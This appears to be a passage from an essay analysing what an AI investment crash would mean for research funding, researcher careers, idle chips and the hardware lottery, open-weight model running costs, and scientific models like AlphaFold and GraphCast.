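That leaves about $200 billion for everyone else in nine months, compared with $168 billion in all of 2025, according to the OECD. The comparison is rough because the two sources count deals differently, but it provides no evidence that AI has deprived other start-ups of funding. If AI investment stopped, a battery company could in principle still raise as much as before.

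In practice it would probably struggle. A venture fund makes money by selling its stakes, often when a company goes public, and its backers put some of the proceeds into the next fund. According to National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026), only 18 companies went public in the third quarter, while 992 private companies valued at $1 billion or more were waiting. Listing them all at that pace would take almost 14 years. A crash in AI shares would make investors warier of all new listings, so the fund that owns the battery company couldn't sell its stake either.

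The companies challenging large models need little money by comparison. The six in the table of funding rounds raised about $3.5 billion, less than 1% of what AI companies raised in the first nine months of 2026. After the dot-com crash, American venture investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. If AI funding fell by the same proportion from its 2025 level, about $50 billion a year would remain, and the six companies would need 7% of that to raise the same amount again. They also have cash, and a research company with $1 billion that spends $200 million a year can operate for five years without raising more.

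Groups without famous founders have less to lose in a crash, because they have received less of the boom's money. The OECD finds that rounds above $100 million made up about 73% of AI venture investment in 2025, and that the share going to early-stage companies has been falling since 2023. CB Insights counted 21% fewer AI deals in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, although the money invested nearly tripled.

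Public money is steadier, but there isn't much of it. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, through the dot-com crash. But the US National Science Foundation has a budget of about $9 billion a year for every field it supports, and Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Universities are more exposed to a crash because many rely on invested endowments. American endowments lost an average of 18.7% in the year to June 2009, and many universities froze hiring.

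### People

More and more AI researchers work for companies because chips are easier to get there, according to a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI (2025)). The association also asks what this means for recruiting professors and keeping students. According to Stanford University's AI Index, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada split about evenly between industry and universities in 2011. By 2022, about 70% went to industry and 20% to universities.

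Universities couldn't take back all the researchers who lost their jobs at AI labs. If the labs dismissed 10,000 researchers, and each cost a university $300,000 a year including students and equipment, the total would be $3 billion a year, a third of the National Science Foundation's budget. Most would find work at large cloud companies, banks, drug companies and robot makers. Some would still do research there, while others would do applied work such as improving fraud detection. Foreign researchers on H-1B visas generally have 60 days to find a new employer, so some would leave the United States and continue their research in another country.

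A crash would help start-ups hire. If a lab pays a researcher $2 million a year, a start-up with a $20 million payroll can match that for ten people, or for 40 if salaries fall to $500,000. Several of the challengers' founders left big companies while the labs were still growing fast, so interest in other approaches already exists. Lower pay would give researchers still at the labs one less reason to stay.

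A crash would take longer to reduce the supply of new researchers. Between 2000 and 2004, the share of new American university students who planned to major in computer science fell by more than 60%, according to the Computing Research Association. Someone who chooses a different degree at 18 isn't available as a doctoral student at 23, even if the field has recovered by then.

### Doubt is not funding

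Many researchers already doubt that scale is enough to reach artificial general intelligence. When AAAI surveyed its community for its report, 76% of those who answered the question said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to get there. The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America.

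The question was about general intelligence and covered all current approaches, although the number is often quoted as a verdict on language models. A model could fall well short of general intelligence and still earn trillions of dollars, so the answers don't imply that the data centres will lose money. The sample wasn't random, and respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

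AAAI published the report in March 2025, before most of the progress described in earlier sections. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the report identified in AI systems at the time, including poor long-term planning and the inability to keep learning. Planning has since improved a great deal, at least on software tasks. Few commercial models yet learn continually by updating their weights from experience. Some respondents might therefore answer differently now, though not necessarily enough to change the majority.

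The respondents also had alternatives in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Neurosymbolic research would be one of the best-funded branches of AI if funding followed their views, but Unreasonable Labs, which takes that approach, raised only $13.5 million.

The difference is reasonable because most people who answered the survey don't control large budgets, and the people who do are asking another question. Investors want to know which company will be worth more within the life of a fund, usually about ten years. They can fully agree with the AAAI report and still buy shares in Anthropic, which has revenue now, rather than fund an approach that may work in 2045. Researchers make the same kind of choice when they doubt scaling but take a job at a lab that does it.

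A crash would strengthen the case against Anthropic, but it wouldn't by itself make the neurosymbolic company worth more, because the investor could buy government bonds instead.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives another reason why good ideas go without support. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

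Neural networks are the main example. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which a computer can split into many small calculations and do at once. Ordinary processors work through complicated instructions one after another and often have to wait for data from memory. Graphics chips do many simple calculations in parallel, as drawing a video game requires. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

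Chipmakers have since tuned their products to the neural networks in commercial use. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better handle objects seen from new angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. They may be a poor idea on any hardware, but a researcher who tries them gets slow experiments and weak results, and can't easily tell whether the design or the chip is the cause. Hooker admits it is hard to know what would have happened with different hardware.

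When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, and makers needed at least three years of demand to recover the cost. So they design chips for ideas that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Chips designed for transformers make transformer research faster, but they could also keep the field from developing alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

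*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful. It recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, because working software gives manufacturers a reason to build them. This advice is sensible for a chip that is two years away, but much less useful for hardware made of new materials, which Hooker expects to take 10 to 20 years.

Most of the approaches in the previous section have already won the hardware lottery, meaning that they suit the chips now available. World models and the Tiny Recursive Model are neural networks that run well on Nvidia's chips, Silver's company has ordered the newest ones, and symbolic search can use ordinary processors. Other approaches need different machines, such as neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's spiking cells, or analogue chips, which calculate with electrical currents instead of digits.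 A crash would give their developers little help, because the chips it left idle would not be the kind they need.

### Who chose scale

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, thinks money, as well as hardware, shaped the field. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-director, says in The New Republic's *What If Tech Execs Don’t Really Need All These Data Centers?* that it is no accident that the industry settled on very large models while cloud companies dominated the labs. Cloud companies sell computing, so they gain from an approach that needs a lot of it, and they can bear costs that would ruin smaller rivals.

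AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* calls the pursuit of scale a choice that kept a handful of firms in control. It also warns that smaller models only partly reduce that control. Microsoft, Google and Meta all released small models while continuing to compete at the largest scale, so using a small model doesn't necessarily make anyone less dependent on them.

The history doesn't fit the strong version of this argument very well. Google owned a large cloud business and invented the transformer, but its DeepMind researchers were working mainly on reinforcement learning. *Transformer* credits OpenAI with working out how to scale transformers and sell the result, after which Google hurried to catch up. If owning data centres had been the decisive reason for scaling, Google should have done it first. Scaling also produced measurable results, which is a simpler explanation of why competitors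 copied it.

A weaker version of the argument is more persuasive. Cloud companies may not have picked the approach, but once it worked they had strong reason to pay for more of it and little reason to pay for methods that would leave their data centers idle. *Too Big to Fail* makes a similar point about infrastructure that outlasts the decision to build it. A crash would weaken the cloud companies' finances, but they would still own the data centers. They would want customers even more, and would gladly rent to any researcher whose method used a lot of compute.

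### Idle chips

After the telecoms boom, only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the preceding few years was in use by 2002, according to The New Republic. AI chips would sit idle on that scale only if demand for compute collapsed. A neocloud's bankruptcy alone wouldn't idle its chips, because the new owner would keep renting them out.

If the labs lost funding, they would free up chips even with the same customers. At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to serving customers, and investors can stop paying for most of the rest.

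The price could then fall a long way. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws around 1.5 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 12 cents an hour. An owner with no better offer could rent the chip out for 50 cents an hour, cover staff and repairs, and still do better than by switching it off. At 50 cents instead of $2.50, RoboJEPA's largest run would cost $33,000 instead of $165,000, and a $500 million frontier run would cost $100 million.

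A university could pay the first of these bills from an ordinary grant, but only a government or a rich company could still pay the second. That larger run would also need tens of thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections between them, and engineers who know how to keep it going.

Cheap chips would also make the hardware lottery more unfair. Suppose a start-up is developing an analogue chip that does the work of $2.50 of graphics-chip rental for 83 cents, a third of the price. That would be a very good product in a boom, but if idle graphics chips rent for 50 cents, nobody needs it, and the start-up fails before it can improve the design. Researchers whose work suits the old chips would get a few years of cheap experiments, while those working on replacements would lose their market.

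### Running a model without training another

Frontier models would also remain usable. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it whatever happens to its developer, and the best ones trail the frontier by only a few months on average. The operating figures DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025 provide the easiest way to estimate the cost of running one without also funding a successor.

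On that day DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 chips to run its V3 and R1 models. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day. The models took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion, so the cost was 52 cents per million tokens generated. A long answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost about half a cent. At 50 cents per chip-hour, it would cost about an eighth of a cent.

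DeepSeek achieved this by keeping its chips busy with millions of users. A university department that wanted a private copy of R1 could fit it on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the department would pay about $175,000 a year, however little it used the server. Newer models are larger. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1, so if running costs rise in proportion, an answer might cost four times as much, which is still only about 2 cents.

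Researchers who have an open-weight model can adapt it to their own subject, connect it to a search engine for newer information, or use its output to train smaller models. They can do all this for years without another frontier training run, but the model would become increasingly out of date on recent events and programming tools. Open-weight developers also need investors, so a crash that ended frontier training would probably end the supply of much better free models too. The best closed models would survive only if someone bought them, and the buyer could decide not to offer them to scientists.

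### Scientific models and the rest of science

Some of AI's best-known contributions to science did not require the budget of a frontier model. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind's GraphCast, described in *Science* in 2023, produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

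| Model | Hardware and training time | Cost at $2.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 64 chips, about 11 days | $42,000 |
| GraphCast | 32 chips, about four weeks | $54,000 |
| Frontier language model (estimate from February 2026) | Tens of thousands of chips or more, weeks or months | $500 million |

The frontier run costs roughly 10,000 times as much as either of the others. The comparison leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which cost DeepMind far more than the final runs. Scientific models are also getting bigger. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, nearly twice as many as Chinchilla. At the prices used for RoboJEPA, that training would still cost less than $2 million.

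The expensive part was the data. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive's American operators estimate that a typical structure costs about $100,000 to determine. At that price, the structures cost about $17 billion, around 400,000 times as much as the final training run. GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records reconstructed by the government-funded European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre has run its own AI forecasting model since February 2025, so European weather forecasting no longer depends on Google's interest in the subject.

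Specialised models could therefore survive a crash as long as governments kept paying for measurements. They would lose some things the boom now provides, such as better chips and well-maintained programming tools. They might also lose DeepMind, which Alphabet pays for out of a business that would also be under pressure.

Most science uses AI lightly or not at all. The World Intellectual Property Organization put global spending on research and development at close to $3 trillion in 2023. In May, Fortune's *Big Tech will spend nearly 700 billion on AI this year* (2026) put the AI build-out at nearly $700 billion, and the figure has since risen to about $750 billion. That equals about a quarter of the world's research spending, but nearly all of it goes on buildings and machines, so cancelling it would not cut research by a quarter.

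The technology companies' own research spending is a better measure of how exposed research is to a crash. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported spending about $210 billion on research in 2024, around 7% of the world total, though Amazon's figure includes the cost of running some of its infrastructure. If all four halved their spending, the world total would fall by about 3.5%, which is less than it has grown in an average year since 2000. A recession caused by the crash would reduce spending further. In 2009, companies in OECD countries cut their real research spending by 4% to 5%, which was painful for the people who lost their jobs, but most of the spending continued.

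Scientific and technological research outside AI would therefore very likely continue. People outside the labs would struggle to notice a difference in cancer research or materials science from one year to the next. They might notice one later, if large models would otherwise have made scientists much more productive. That loss can't be estimated with any confidence, because the productivity gain is mostly a forecast.

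### Freed resources and lost confidence

Very little of the money for data centres could move to better ideas after a crash, though people who expect a crash to help research usually assume it would. Companies have already spent some of it on buildings and chips, and the rest belongs to shareholders and lenders, who can put it into government bonds, houses or oil. After the dot-com crash, total venture investment stayed low for years, but biotechnology lost a much smaller share of its funding than internet companies did. Investors could evidently tell a drug company from an online shop. They may find it harder to tell LeCun's company from OpenAI, since both describe themselves as building AI.

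A crash would free researchers and chips for other work, but only for a limited time. Dismissed researchers would find other jobs within months, and the chips would wear out or become obsolete within years, while investors could take a decade or more to regain confidence. Someone with money would therefore have to act early, most likely governments or start-ups that raised large sums before the crash. At 50 cents per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent about 228,000 chips for a year. That would be a large public research programme, but small compared with what governments spend on defence or health.

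A slump would be hardest on ideas that work well in small experiments but need a very large one to confirm them. Researchers could do the early work on idle chips, with an open-weight model to help write the code. Then they would have to persuade someone to pay $100 million for a test, just after many investors had lost fortunes on larger neural networks. Neural network researchers had a similar problem in 1988, when DARPA approved far less funding than they had asked for.
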